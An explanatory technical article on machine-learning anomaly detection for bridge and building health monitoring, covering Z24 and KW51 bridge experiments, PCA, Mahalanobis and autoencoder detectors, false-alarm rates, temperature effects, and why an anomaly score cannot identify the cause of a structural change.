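# Detecting and explaining structural change: machine-learning anomaly detection on bridges and buildings

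## What does an anomaly detector on a bridge or building measure?

Structural health monitoring uses permanent or repeated sensor measurements to judge the condition of a bridge, building or other structure. In vibration-based monitoring, engineers attach accelerometers to the structure, record how it moves under traffic and wind, and look for changes that might indicate damage. An anomaly detector is a program that automates this search. It takes a stretch of vibration data and returns an anomaly score, a single number for how far that stretch departs from the healthy baseline, which is data recorded while the structure was assumed to be sound. A score above a set threshold raises an alarm.

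The anomaly score measures how far new sensor data are from past behaviour. It has no unit that an inspector could check on site, such as millimetres of settlement or a percentage of lost stiffness.

### From acceleration to natural frequency

An accelerometer on a bridge deck produces a long column of numbers. At 100 readings per second, a recording of eleven minutes holds about 65,500 of them. Two such recordings of the same sound bridge look quite different, because lorries and gusts arrive at random moments. Engineers get round this by computing the power spectral density, which gives the power of the vibration at each frequency f:

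S(f) = lim (T→∞) (1/T) · E[ |X_T(f)|² ]

Here X_T(f) is the Fourier transform of a recording lasting T seconds, which gives its content at frequency f, and E is the average over many recordings. Squaring the magnitude keeps the strength of the waves but discards their timing. Because real recordings are finite, analysts usually estimate S(f) by Welch's method, in which they cut the recording into overlapping segments, transform each one and average the results.

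In *Explainable Deep Learning for Structural Health Monitoring in Smart City Infrastructure*, a master's thesis on the Swiss Z24 bridge, Yusuf (2026) used segments of 1,024 readings. At 100 readings per second, this gives frequency bins about 0.1 Hz wide. Yusuf then took logarithms of the powers because the raw values spanned six orders of magnitude. Each 41-second window became a table of 1,540 numbers, with 308 frequencies for each of five sensor channels.

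The peaks in such a spectrum lie near the structure's natural frequencies, the rates at which it swings when something disturbs it and then leaves it alone. The simplest case is a mass m on a spring of stiffness k:

f = (1/2π) · √(k/m)

A stiffer spring raises the frequency because it pulls the mass back faster, and a heavier mass lowers it because it responds more slowly. In a building, the columns and walls supply most of the stiffness and the floors supply much of the mass. In a bridge, the deck supplies much of both. Real structures have many natural frequencies, each with its own mode shape (the pattern in which the structure bends or twists) and damping (how fast the motion dies away).

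Damage such as cracking reduces the stiffness k and so lowers the natural frequency, which makes that frequency a damage-sensitive feature. Because frequency is proportional to the square root of k, a 10% loss of stiffness lowers it by only about 5%, and a crack in one member reduces the stiffness of the whole structure by much less than 10%.

### The Z24 bridge

The Z24 bridge carried a local road over the A1 motorway between Bern and Zurich. It was a hollow concrete box girder, held in compression by steel tendons, with a 30 m main span and two 14 m side spans. According to *bridge z24*, a short history from the international structural health monitoring society ISHMII, it was built in 1961–63 and was in relatively good condition, but had to make way for new railway tracks. Before its demolition at the end of 1998, the European research project SIMCES used it for an experiment that no owner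 would permit on a bridge in service.

*Towards extraction of vibration-based damage indicators* (Limongelli, Chatzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a bridge experiment that began with about a year of monitoring. Sixteen accelerometers recorded 65,536 readings every hour, while other instruments tracked the bridge's temperature in detail. Some accelerometers drifted and a few failed.

Between 4 August and 9 September 1998, the researchers then worked through 17 test stages, including undamaged references and transitional states. To imitate a sinking foundation, they lowered the pier on the Koppigen side by 20, 40, 80 and 95 mm, then restored it. Later stages imitated spalled concrete, a landslide at an abutment and concrete hinges, and the last ones involved failed tendon anchorages and ruptured tendons. At each stage, the team moved most of the accelerometers through nine layouts but left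 the five channels in Yusuf's tables in place as a common reference.

Brincker, Andersen and Zhang (2002), in *Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge*, extracted six natural frequencies at each stage, using only vibration from ordinary traffic. The first frequency, for vertical bending of the deck, and the third, for bending combined with twisting, are enough to show the pattern.

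| Stage | First frequency (Hz) | Change | Third frequency (Hz) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3.88 | – | 9.83 | – |
| Pier lowered 20 mm | 3.87 | −0.3% | 9.84 | +0.1% |
| Pier lowered 40 mm | 3.86 | −0.5% | 9.77 | −0.6% |
| Pier lowered 80 mm | 3.76 | −3.1% | 9.40 | −4.4% |
| Pier lowered 95 mm | 3.69 | −4.9% | 9.25 | −5.9% |
| Pier restored | 3.86 | −0.5% | 9.78 | −0.5% |

By the one-spring formula, the drop in the first frequency at 80 mm corresponds to a stiffness loss of about 6%. At 20 and 40 mm, the same frequency changed by 0.01 and 0.02 Hz, at most about a fifth of the width of one of Yusuf's frequency bins.

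Brincker and colleagues caution that these quantities depend on stiffness, not strength. Their figures show that a bridge can lose a good part of its load-bearing structure with little change in its vibration frequencies. By the last stage, four of the 16 anchor heads had failed and six of the 16 tendons had ruptured, but all six frequencies were still within 1% of their values at the concrete-hinge stage, before any of these failures.

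Natural frequencies can also shift substantially without damage. Air temperature at the Z24 ranged from −9 to 36 °C during monitoring. *On the application of topological data analysis* (2022) reports that this changed the natural frequency by about 30%, compared with about 7% for the damage. Yusuf gives 14–18% for temperature over a year and 3–8% for typical early damage. The temperature estimates differ, but both exceed the change from damage. In severe cold the frequencies rose, which *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) attributes to stiffening of the deck. Temperature therefore changes k in the formula, as a crack does. Traffic changes m, because heavy vehicles add mass and lower the frequencies while they are on the deck.

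Peeters and De Roeck (2001), who analysed the year of monitoring, distinguished normal changes caused by the environment from abnormal ones caused by a loss of stiffness, a distinction the field still uses. They used data from the healthy bridge to model each frequency as a function of temperature, and treated a frequency outside the model's confidence interval as suspect. They concluded only that something other than temperature, "for instance damage", had probably caused it.

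### Why training uses healthy data alone

A program trained to tell damaged structures from healthy ones needs labelled examples of both, but examples of damage hardly exist. A bridge spends nearly all its life in working order, damaging one deliberately is expensive, and the next failure may follow a mechanism that nobody has recorded. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, describe this as the usual situation in anomaly detection, where labelled anomalies are missing or too few to represent all the ways things can go wrong. The common solution is to model only normal data and treat any large departure from the model as an anomaly.

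Under one formal definition, an anomaly is any observation x for which p(x) ≤ τ, where p is the probability density of normal data and τ is a small threshold. An observation therefore qualifies if it is improbable, whether or not damage caused it. In *Smart Sensing for Safer Bridges*, Jaiswal, Hellum and Heiberg (2026) list structural damage, unusual loading, environmental influences and faulty sensors as possible causes of anomalies on a bridge.

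The approach also depends on a complete baseline. Ruff and colleagues warn of problems when the distribution of normal data changes. If engineers train a detector on data recorded on a bridge between May and September, the first hard frost may well trigger an alarm, which would be correct under the definition above.

### Three detectors

Three detectors recur in work on explaining alarms. Each turns a list of features x into one score, but they differ in how they represent the healthy data.

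**Mahalanobis distance.** The analyst computes the mean μ of the healthy feature vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The score of a new observation is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

D² is a squared distance from the healthy average, with each direction scaled by how much healthy data vary along it. Suppose two natural frequencies normally rise and fall together with temperature, with a correlation of 0.9. A day when both are one standard deviation above average scores about 1, but a day when one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below scores 20, even though neither frequency is unusual on its own. The usual thresholds for D² assume that healthy data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the Z24 frequencies deviate somewhat from that.

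**Principal component analysis (PCA) with reconstruction error.** PCA finds the directions in which healthy data vary most. The analyst keeps the leading ones as the columns of a matrix P, rebuilds each observation from those directions alone, and scores what is left over:

x̂ = μ + P Pᵀ (x − μ),  s = (1/d) · ‖x − x̂‖²

where d is the number of features. Variation that was common in the healthy data, such as a seasonal drift, lies mostly within the kept directions and adds little to s. By the same token, damage that imitates the seasonal drift adds little either.

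Yan (2026), in *An Edge-Computing Reference Architecture for Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring*, applied this method to bridges in service, including KW51, a steel railway bridge in Leuven, Belgium. Yan turned each one-minute window of data from one sensor into an image of 100 time steps by 200 frequencies and kept enough directions to account for 95% of the healthy variance (810 for KW51). In a preliminary run, the reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.89 with the window's overall vibration level, so it largely measured how hard traffic was shaking the bridge rather than changes in the structure. Yan removed this effect by subtracting each window's mean log power before scoring.

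**Autoencoder.** An autoencoder is a neural network with a narrow middle. One half, the encoder E, compresses the input to a few numbers, and the other half, the decoder G, tries to rebuild the input from them. Training on healthy data adjusts the network until the copies are good. For a spectrum with F frequencies and C channels the score is again the mean squared difference between input and copy:

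x̂ = G(E(x)),  s = (1/FC) · Σ_f Σ_c (x_fc − x̂_fc)²

The working assumption is that the network reproduces familiar spectra well and unfamiliar ones badly. Unlike PCA, it can capture nonlinear relations among features. Unlike the usual Mahalanobis test, it doesn't assume Gaussian data, an advantage that *Navigating Uncertainties in Machine Learning for Structural Dynamics* (2024) stresses. But it has many parameters to fit. Yusuf's network compresses 1,540 numbers into 32 and has about 1.19 million parameters. Yusuf fitted them on 216 healthy windows and held back another 54 to decide when to stop training.

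### Thresholds and measures of accuracy

To turn scores into alarms, the analyst scores healthy data not used to fit the model and sets the threshold near the top of the range of those scores. Yusuf used the 95th, 97.5th and 99th percentiles of the healthy scores, for expected false-alarm rates of 5%, 2.5% and 1%. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) applies the same percentile rule to the squared Mahalanobis distance. Yan used the median healthy score plus 2.5 standard deviations. In each case, the expected false-alarm rate holds only while new healthy data resemble the data used to set the threshold. Even a rate that holds can be a burden, because six sensors scored once a minute produce 8,640 scores a day, and a 1% false-alarm rate means about 86 false flags daily unless the system averages the scores over longer periods.

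Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of changed records that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of healthy records that it does not flag, so the false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. For example, engineers strengthened deficient connections on the KW51 bridge in 2019, and Yan treated the repaired state as the reference and the earlier state as the changed one. The detector left 534 of 540 reference windows unflagged, a specificity of 98.9%, and flagged 1,963 of 5,550 windows from before the repair, a sensitivity of 35.4%.

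Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen changed record scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. On KW51 it was 0.925. A detector can rank records well and still miss most of the changed ones at a strict threshold, so sensitivity and specificity are worth checking whenever AUROC is a paper's main result.

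All these measures require knowing which records came from a changed structure, and nobody knows this for an ordinary working bridge. Jaiswal and colleagues collected 3.8 million strain readings from a Norwegian bridge over eleven days in June 2026, but could not compute precision or recall for their detectors because none of the readings were labelled. This is why the field relies heavily on the Z24 bridge and the few other structures with a documented change.

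### The ladder of damage identification

Engineers commonly order the questions about damage so that each generally depends on the answers to the earlier ones. *Full-scale modal testing of a Hawk T1A aircraft for benchmarking vibration-based methods* (Haywood-Alexander, Mills and colleagues, 2023) lists five: whether damage exists, where it is, what type it is, how severe it is, and how much useful life remains. Other authors list four, leaving out type or merging it with severity.

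An anomaly score belongs on the lowest step. Brincker and colleagues phrase the question at that step as "did any significant physical changes take place?", but a rise in the score doesn't establish even that, because frost or a loose sensor can also cause it. Yan places the KW51 detector on the same step.

The aircraft study tested in the laboratory whether a score could reveal more than the presence of a change. The team attached three different masses at three positions along a wing to simulate damage without harming it, and computed the Mahalanobis distance from eight spectral lines between 155 and 157 Hz. The score easily separated the altered wing from the unaltered one, but did not discernibly separate small masses from large ones or one position from another.

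This happens largely because all observations with the same D² lie on the surface of an ellipsoid around the healthy mean, so a light mass at the tip can give the same D² as a heavy one further in. Reconstruction errors behave similarly. They are sums of squares, so an error of a given size adds the same amount to the total whether it comes from a sensor beside the sinking pier or one in the middle of the span.

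## How accurately do detectors flag structural change?

Detector accuracy varies greatly between bridges. Yan applied the same procedure to public recordings from three working bridges, and the detector that ranked the KW51 bridge's data well missed a real fracture on another bridge.

### One procedure on three bridges

Yan fitted a separate PCA model and set a separate threshold for each bridge. Yan randomly assigned whole recordings from the reference condition to training (60%), threshold-setting (20%) or testing (20%), so no test recording had contributed to the model. Recordings from the changed condition were used only for testing.

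A repair from May to September 2019 joined the diagonals of the KW51 bridge more firmly to the deck and arches, and shifted the bridge's fourteen tracked natural frequencies by 0.3–2.7%. Yan compared January 2019 with January 2020 because, if the seasons had differed, the effect of temperature could have been mistaken for a structural change.

The Vänersborg bridge in Sweden is a steel railway bridge with a span that tilts open. During an opening on 9 March 2023, a crack spread in one member of the truss that carries the counterweight, and Yan compared openings before and after that date. The Chillon viaduct, a concrete bridge in Switzerland, had no known change, so its data can only be used to test for false alarms. The recordings run from late March to early June 2017, at air temperatures of 7–26 °C.

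| | KW51 | Chillon | Vänersborg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Repair of weak connections | None | Fracture in one member |
| Reference test windows | 540 | 4,136 | 720 |
| Changed test windows | 5,550 | – | 400 |
| AUROC | 0.925 | – | 0.620 |
| Sensitivity | 35.37% | – | 2.25% |
| Specificity | 98.89% | 99.44% | 95.69% |

Each window is one minute of data from one sensor, which partly explains the low sensitivity on KW51. When Yan averaged the errors over each five-minute recording and all six sensors, every recording from before the repair had an average error at least as high as the highest from after it. However, only 18 test recordings came from after the repair, and choosing a threshold that separates the two groups would have required data from both. The average error exceeded the threshold Yan had actually set in 49 of the 185 recordings from before the repair.

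At Vänersborg, the detector raised alarms less often after the fracture (9 of 400 windows) than before it (31 of 720). The average spectra before and after the fracture differed only in a few frequency bins between 20 and 85 Hz, while the opening manoeuvre dominated each one-minute window. Yan did not use the bridge's sixteen strain gauges. The result is therefore evidence against a general-purpose detector using five accelerometers, but a detector designed around the opening sequence might have caught the fracture.

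The random draw on Chillon took recordings from the whole spring, so the data used for training and setting the threshold covered much the same weather as the test data. The 99.44% specificity therefore shows that a detector can tolerate temperatures already present in its baseline, but not how it would perform in frost.

### Why a linear model was enough

Yan also trained a 34.3-million-parameter Transformer, a neural network that learns how the parts of its input relate to one another. It cuts each spectral image into 400 patches, hides 80% of them and learns to fill in the hidden ones from the rest. The anomaly score is its error in filling in the hidden patches.

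With the same data and threshold rule as PCA, the Transformer reached a slightly lower AUROC on KW51, at 0.905. The gap was much wider at strict thresholds. PCA flagged 38.52% of the changed windows and the Transformer 8.68% when false alarms were held to 1%, compared with 68.13% and 52.13% at 5%. On Chillon the Transformer's specificity was 94.08%, and on Vänersborg its AUROC was 0.517, close to chance.

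The change on KW51 helps explain this. The repair moved a few spectral peaks by a few bins, so some bins lost power and their neighbours gained it. Each bin is a separate input to PCA, and a weighted sum of inputs can detect such a pattern without a nonlinear step. The Transformer also had only 1,620 training windows, about one for every 21,000 parameters. Yan concludes that this class of change doesn't need nonlinear capacity. The evidence doesn't support a broader conclusion, because only one of the three bridges had a change that either model could detect, and Yan trained the Transformer once per bridge.

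The Transformer result also depended heavily on the scoring method. When Yan gave the same trained network images with nothing hidden, its AUROC on KW51 fell to 0.401, meaning it ranked the two conditions in the wrong order more often than not. The network had never trained on complete images, so its error mainly reflected that mismatch.

### A failed first configuration and two false cues

Yan's first configuration detected neither of the two documented changes. For all three bridges, it used 11.9-second windows, 0.1 Hz frequency bins, and spectra that kept the absolute level of vibration.

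The frequency bins were too coarse for KW51, where the repair had moved the frequencies by only 0.02–0.19 Hz, so many of the shifts would have stayed inside a single bin. Finer bins require longer recordings, because the smallest difference a spectrum can resolve, in hertz, is roughly one divided by the segment length in seconds. Resolving 0.05 Hz takes about 20 seconds, which is longer than the entire original window. The final configuration used 20-second segments within one-minute windows.

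Keeping the absolute vibration level in the data introduced a false cue, a difference that affects the score but is unrelated to the structure's condition. Reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.89 with vibration level, so the level accounted for about 79% of the variation in the error (0.89² ≈ 0.79).

The set of working sensors was another false cue. KW51 had accelerometers on its arches in the reference year but not in the earlier one, so a detector could have told the two years apart by that difference alone. Yan kept only the six deck accelerometers that worked in both years. Either cue can produce a good AUROC unrelated to the connections, and an explanation of the resulting alarm would then give engineers the wrong cause.

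Yan found the better settings partly by comparing the bin width with the documented frequency shift, which an owner monitoring for unknown damage would not have. The detector therefore reached its AUROC of 0.925 with settings suited to a known change, and it may do worse on another bridge where the change isn't known in advance.

### How many false alerts this means

The specificity of 98.89% on KW51 corresponds to 6 false alarms in 540 windows, or 1.11%. At that rate, continuous monitoring with six sensors, which together produce 8,640 windows a day, would give about 96 false alarms daily. The KW51 data contain only six five-minute recordings a day, which would give two false alarms.

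Six false alerts are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 2.4%, or roughly 45 to 210 false alerts a day, and even this assumes that the windows are independent. They came from 18 recordings, and windows from the same recording share trains and weather. False alerts are therefore likely to cluster, with quiet weeks followed by a cold day that triggers hundreds.

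Chillon had half the false-alarm rate of KW51 but almost the same expected number of false alarms per day. Its eleven sensors would produce 15,840 windows a day, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.56%, about 88 of them would be false alarms.

Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on how much of the data comes from the changed condition. Yan's precision on KW51 was 99.70%, but 91% of the test windows came from the changed condition. If only 1% did, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 24%, so about three in four alerts would be false.

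Counting alerts over a day makes structural change much easier to detect. At a sensitivity of 35.37%, the KW51 bridge would produce about 3,060 alerts a day in its earlier condition and 96 in the reference condition. An engineer could act on that difference without relying on any single alert, provided the false-alarm rate stays steady through the year.

### Results from other bridges

In *Disentangling Damage from Operational Variability* (2026), Jian, Stoura and colleagues tested a detector on openLAB, a full-scale concrete research bridge in Bautzen, Germany. Over three days in May 2025, the experimenters loaded one girder until it had cracks up to 0.5 mm wide and a permanent deformation of 5.7 mm, then drilled into the concrete and cut prestressing strands. Two shakers added vibration for part of the time.

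The detector is an autoencoder that compresses each ten-second window into two sets of 128 numbers. One set is meant to carry information about damage, and the other to absorb the effects of weather and excitation. Training pushes the damage set to stay constant across windows from the first afternoon, when the structure was healthy. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance of the damage set from its healthy average, and the detector flags a window when its score exceeds the 95th percentile of the baseline scores.

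Overall, the detector flagged 32.4% of damaged windows at a specificity of 80.2%. The threshold should have given about 5% false alarms, but nearly 20% of the healthy windows in the evaluation exceeded it. The results varied greatly with the source of vibration:

| Source of vibration | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient only | 7.7% | 96.6% |
| Shaker on span 1 | 43.0% | 74.2% |
| Shaker on span 2, where most of the damage was | 43.9% | 84.5% |
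| Both shakers | 72.4% | 64.2% |

Jian and colleagues attribute the improvement to stronger excitation. This is plausible, but specificity fell as sensitivity rose, so part of the gain came from the detector flagging more windows overall, including healthy ones. Most bridges have no shakers, so the ambient figures are closest to ordinary monitoring. Under ambient conditions, the detector flagged 7.7% of damaged windows and 3.4% of healthy ones, although the damage included visible cracks and cut strands.

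A different approach is to measure the weather and correct for it. Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss (2026), in *Removal of Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring through Conditional Covariances*, let both the healthy average and the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance depend on the current conditions z, such as temperature and humidity:

D²(x, z) = (x − μ(z))ᵀ Σ(z)⁻¹ (x − μ(z))

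The usual correction changes only the average μ. Changing the covariance Σ as well matters when measurements scatter more in some weather, as the natural frequencies of the KW51 bridge do in the cold.

Researchers tested an anomaly-detection method on strain data from the Vahrendorfer Stadtweg bridge, a 50 m concrete bridge over a motorway near Hamburg. They trained models on data from July 2023 to the start of February 2024, then tried to detect sandbags placed at the middle of the bridge, which added 680 kg, then 1,420 kg, then 2,160 kg, for ten days each. A simple model, in which each weather variable has a separate effect, raised false alarms at 13 time points before the sandbags were placed. A more flexible model, in which the variables could interact, raised false alarms at 65 and detected the added mass at fewer time points.

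Neumann and colleagues suggest that February brought combinations of temperature and humidity that were rare or absent in the training data, where the flexible model was less stable. Yan also found no benefit from a larger model, though for a different reason. Even the simple model exceeded its nominal false-alarm rate. Its limit should flag one healthy time point in 1,000, or about three in the roughly 3,000 ten-minute averages that span three weeks.

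False alarms clustered in cold weather on KW51 too. *Multivariate Long-term Profile Monitoring with Application to the KW51 Railway Bridge* (2025) reports alarms from the start of the repair, along with four or twelve false ones, depending on how strongly the method smoothed the data over time. Most or all of the false alarms fell in late January and early February 2019, possibly because temperatures were at the edge of the training range. Neumann and colleagues largely removed such clusters by using the weather-dependent distance, although one of their five models still gave a few false alarms at the end of January with a lower limit.

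January 2019 is also Yan's "changed" month, so a cold spell may explain some of the difference that Yan detected. The cold spell is unlikely to explain all of it, because recordings from throughout that month scored at least as high as any test recording from January 2020.

### How far temperature moves the Z24's frequencies

The lower of the two estimates for the Z24, 14–18%, comes from Peeters and De Roeck, who found that the first four natural frequencies varied by that much over about ten months.

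Xia, Chen and colleagues recount in *Temperature Effect on Vibration Properties of Civil Structures* that the bridge's first two vibration frequencies rose by about 10% as the temperature fell from 0 to −7 °C. Above freezing, they changed only slightly. The first fell as the road surface warmed, while the second rose as the underside of the deck warmed.

A simple calculation shows how unusual the frost effect is. For a uniform beam, Xia and colleagues derive

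δf/f = ½ (θ_T + θ_E) δT

where δf/f is the relative change in frequency, δT is the change in temperature, θ_T is the material's thermal expansion coefficient and θ_E is the relative change in its elastic modulus (its resistance to stretching) per degree. With their values for concrete, 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ and −3.0 × 10⁻³, the frequency falls by about 0.15% for each degree of warming. Cooling by 7 °C should then raise it by about 1%, a tenth of what happened on the Z24. Most of the remainder came from the asphalt on the deck, which stiffened as it froze. For steel, the formula gives only about 0.02% per degree.

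Lowering a pier of the Z24 bridge by 95 mm reduced the bridge's first natural frequency by 4.9%. A week of hard frost could raise the same frequency by twice that amount, so a detector that used only this frequency could flag a sound bridge or miss a lowered pier during a frost.

Other bridges resemble the Z24 in this respect. Xia and colleagues cite the Alamosa Canyon Bridge in the United States, whose first three frequencies varied by 4.7%, 6.6% and 5.0% within 24 hours. On another American bridge, the I-40 over the Rio Grande, researchers cut a girder from the middle of its web through to the bottom flange, and the bridge's first three frequencies fell by 7.7%, 4.1% and 0.3%.

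### Why benchmark scores can flatter

The way researchers divide their data raises some scores. Jian and colleagues cut their recordings into windows that overlap by half, then divided these among training, validation and test sets. A test window can therefore share half its readings with a training window. Yan prevented this by assigning whole recordings to one set or another, but recordings made close together in time still share the same weather. The KW51 reference data contain only 15 days of recordings, so the test set included no seasons absent from the training set.

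Short measurement campaigns also make it hard to separate the effects of damage from those of other changes, such as weather. Brincker and colleagues report that the Z24 bridge was measured during the night after each new damage stage, so the weather differed between stages. The Hamburg sandbag tests have the same problem. According to *Data Set of Load Tests and Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), the added masses changed the natural frequencies only slightly, and the temperature was not independent of the loading stage. A detector that responded to temperature could therefore appear to respond to the load.

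The choice of damage affects measured accuracy just as much. Experimenters tend to impose changes large enough to measure, and some kinds are much easier to detect than others. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* describes a progressive damage test on the S101 bridge in which lowering a column clearly changed the natural frequencies, but cutting tendons had no significant influence on them. Tests on the Z24 bridge showed much the same contrast between lowering a pier and rupturing tendons. An average score over all damage stages can therefore depend largely on how many of them involve a lowered support.

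Other studies make the detector's task easier. Valluzzi (2026), in *Semi-Supervised LSTM–Deep Autoencoder Framework for Anomaly Detection and Resilient Predictive Maintenance*, included a small proportion of damaged Z24 samples in training and reports better results than conventional methods. Those results are weak evidence that the model would detect kinds of damage it had not seen before. Giorgi, Tordela and colleagues (2026), in *An LSTM Autoencoder-Based Approach for Monitoring Railway Bridges*, modelled a real bridge over the Ticino in Italy, but trained and tested their detector on simulated accelerations without sensor noise or track irregularities. Their results show how the detector performs in that simulation, but a field test would have to include both noise and irregularities.

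The documented change to KW51 is a repair. Neumann and colleagues used the bridge before the repair as the reference, while Yan used the bridge after it. Both approaches work because the detectors respond to a difference in either direction. But a repair alters many connections within a few months, whereas corrosion or fatigue may take years, and an owner who regularly updates the baseline could gradually include slow damage in it.

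A repair also gives an owner reason to set a new baseline. *Systematic critical review of structural health monitoring under environmental and operational variability* (Rezazadeh, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Tamar suspension bridge in Britain, where new stay cables and a new deck immediately invalidated the earlier measurements. Routine maintenance can interfere as well. In May 2021, workers stored new rails on the KW51 bridge for several days. According to *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM* (2026), the rails added about 120 kg per metre and may have altered the bridge's vibration. An alarm during that time could have correctly detected the added weight rather than damage.

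## Why can an alarm be correct and still give no reason?

If the rails stored on the KW51 bridge had triggered an alarm, the alarm would have been correct, but an engineer could not have told from the anomaly score whether the bridge had gained mass or lost stiffness.

Information about the cause can disappear in three ways. A detector compresses many features into one score. Different physical causes can produce identical features, so the detector cannot distinguish them. And a trained model may respond to patterns in the data that are unrelated to the structure. Attribution, which divides the score among its inputs, can recover some of what compression discards and expose a pattern that isn't structural, but it cannot separate two causes that produce the same features.

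### Two frequencies and three causes

Take a structure with natural frequencies of 4.00 and 5.00 Hz. While it is healthy, each frequency varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5%, or 0.020 and 0.025 Hz. The Mahalanobis distance then reduces to

D = √(z₁² + z₂²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the changes in the two frequencies, counted in standard deviations. If the healthy data are Gaussian, a threshold of D = 3.03 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. Three quite different changes all exceed it by the same amount:

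| Change | First frequency (Hz) | Second frequency (Hz) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Stiffness falls by 4% everywhere | 3.919 (−2.02%) | 4.899 (−2.02%) | 5.71 |
| B. Mass rises by 4.17% everywhere | 3.919 (−2.02%) | 4.899 (−2.02%) | 5.71 |
| C. Local damage affects only the first mode | 3.886 (−2.86%) | 5.000 (no change) | 5.71 |

The local damage could be a crack at a point where the second mode hardly bends the structure. Many other changes would give the same distance, including some that raise the frequencies. If frost stiffened the whole structure by 4.1%, both frequencies would rise by 2.02% and D would again be 5.71, because squaring removes the sign.

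Attribution can separate the local damage from the uniform stiffness loss. D² is 32.7 in both cases, but each frequency contributes half of it under the uniform loss, while the first contributes all of it under the local damage. An engineer could see this by looking at the two frequencies themselves, but tracing a score back to the 1,540 inputs of Yusuf's autoencoder is much harder. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, call this task "in some sense an inverse problem".

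No calculation from these two frequencies alone can separate the stiffness loss from the added mass, whether it is a score, an attribution or a neural network. Frequency is proportional to √(k/m), so multiplying k by 0.96 has the same effect as dividing m by 0.96. A longer recording would only give more precise values of the same two frequencies. Labelled examples wouldn't help either, because a classifier that receives identical inputs with different labels can at best choose the more common cause.

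### How features lose the cause

Some information is lost before any detector runs. Doebling, Farrar and Prime (1998), in *A Summary Review of Vibration-Based Damage Identification Methods*, give the example of a test with 1,024 readings at each of 100 points, or 102,400 numbers. If engineers identify 20 modes from it, they keep at most 2,040 numbers: a frequency, a damping value and 100 mode-shape amplitudes for each mode. They accept the loss because these quantities are easier to interpret than the raw recordings. A detector that uses only the frequencies keeps 20 numbers.

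Keeping the whole spectrum would barely help separate the uniform stiffness loss from the added mass. If damping is light, the heavier structure has almost the same spectrum as the softened one, with about 8% less power at every frequency (0.96² ≈ 0.92). Ordinary variation in traffic easily hides a difference of that size, and Yan's correction for vibration level would remove it.

A more general formula shows how many causes can fit the same frequencies. If engineers divide a structure into parts, then for small changes

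δf/f ≈ ½ Σ_j ( v_j · δk_j/k_j − t_j · δm_j/m_j )

Here v_j is the share of the mode's strain energy (the energy of bending and stretching) in part j, and t_j is the share of its kinetic energy. A bridge divided into 20 parts has 40 unknowns, one stiffness change and one mass change for each part. The six frequencies that Brincker and colleagues extracted from the Z24 would supply only six equations. Engineers can narrow the possible answers by assuming, for example, that the mass is constant and only one part has changed, but the diagnosis depends partly on those assumptions.

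In the 1970s and early 1980s, the offshore oil industry tried to detect damage to platforms from their vibration. Doebling and colleagues report that measurements above the waterline gave reliable information only about frequencies. These frequencies could change without damage, because marine growth added substantial mass to the platforms and the fluid levels in their tanks varied. The tests also showed that frequencies alone might not be enough to pinpoint damage. The industry had mostly abandoned the approach by the mid-1980s.

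### Damage at mirror-image places

The location of damage is also ambiguous when a structure is symmetrical. An early method by Cawley and Adams (1979), summarised by Doebling and colleagues, located damage in composite materials by comparing the frequency shifts of two modes. For small damage, each shift is roughly the severity multiplied by a number that depends on the location. Dividing one shift by the other cancels the severity, so the ratio depends only on the location.

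Cawley and Adams used a model to predict how a local loss of stiffness at each point on a grid would shift the structure's natural frequencies. They compared the predicted and measured ratios of these shifts for several pairs of modes and chose the point with the lowest error. The method assumed that only one place was damaged. On a perfectly symmetrical structure, two mirror-image points have the same ratios for every pair of modes, so their errors are equal.

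A small added mass ε on a uniform beam resting on simple supports makes the tie easy to see. If the beam has mass M and length L, and the added mass sits at distance x from one end, the nth frequency changes by

δf_n/f_n ≈ −(ε/M) · sin²(nπx/L)

If a mass equal to 1% of the beam's own mass is added a quarter of the way along, the first three frequencies fall by 0.5%, 1.0% and 0.5%. Adding it three-quarters of the way along lowers them by the same amounts. Measuring more frequencies would not distinguish the two positions, because the effect on every frequency is symmetrical about the middle of the beam. A local change can also affect one mode without affecting another. For example, a mass at midspan lowers the first frequency but not the second. A crack behaves similarly, except that its effect depends on how sharply the mode bends the beam at that point rather than on how far the beam moves.

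Rubio, Fernández-Sáez and Morassi (2016), in *Point mass identification in rectangular plates from minimal natural frequency data*, derived the corresponding result for a plate. The changes in its first three frequencies determine the size of one small added mass and narrow its position to a set of mirror-image points, generally four. In their numerical simulations, the method was accurate as long as measurement and model errors were smaller than the frequency changes. Real bridges are only approximately symmetrical, so the same change at mirror-image points affects the frequencies slightly differently, but the difference may be smaller than the normal scatter. The Z24 had side spans of equal length, so lowering its other pier would probably have shifted the frequencies by very similar amounts.

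Rubio and colleagues also restate the general result that adding mass or removing stiffness can lower a frequency or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. A rise in every frequency during a cold week therefore points to stiffening, and an engineer can rule out extra weight or cracking alone as the cause. The engineer needs the signed changes to draw that conclusion, because D is the same for a rise and a fall of equal size.

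### Measurements that would separate the causes

In a static load test, an engineer parks a truck of known weight on the structure and measures the deflection. In the worked example, the uniform stiffness loss increases that deflection by 4.17% (1/0.96 ≈ 1.0417), while the added mass leaves it unchanged. The test doesn't prove that cracking reduced the stiffness, because warming of about 13 °C would reduce it by the same 4%, according to the figure for concrete that Xia and colleagues use. The engineer therefore also needs the temperature.

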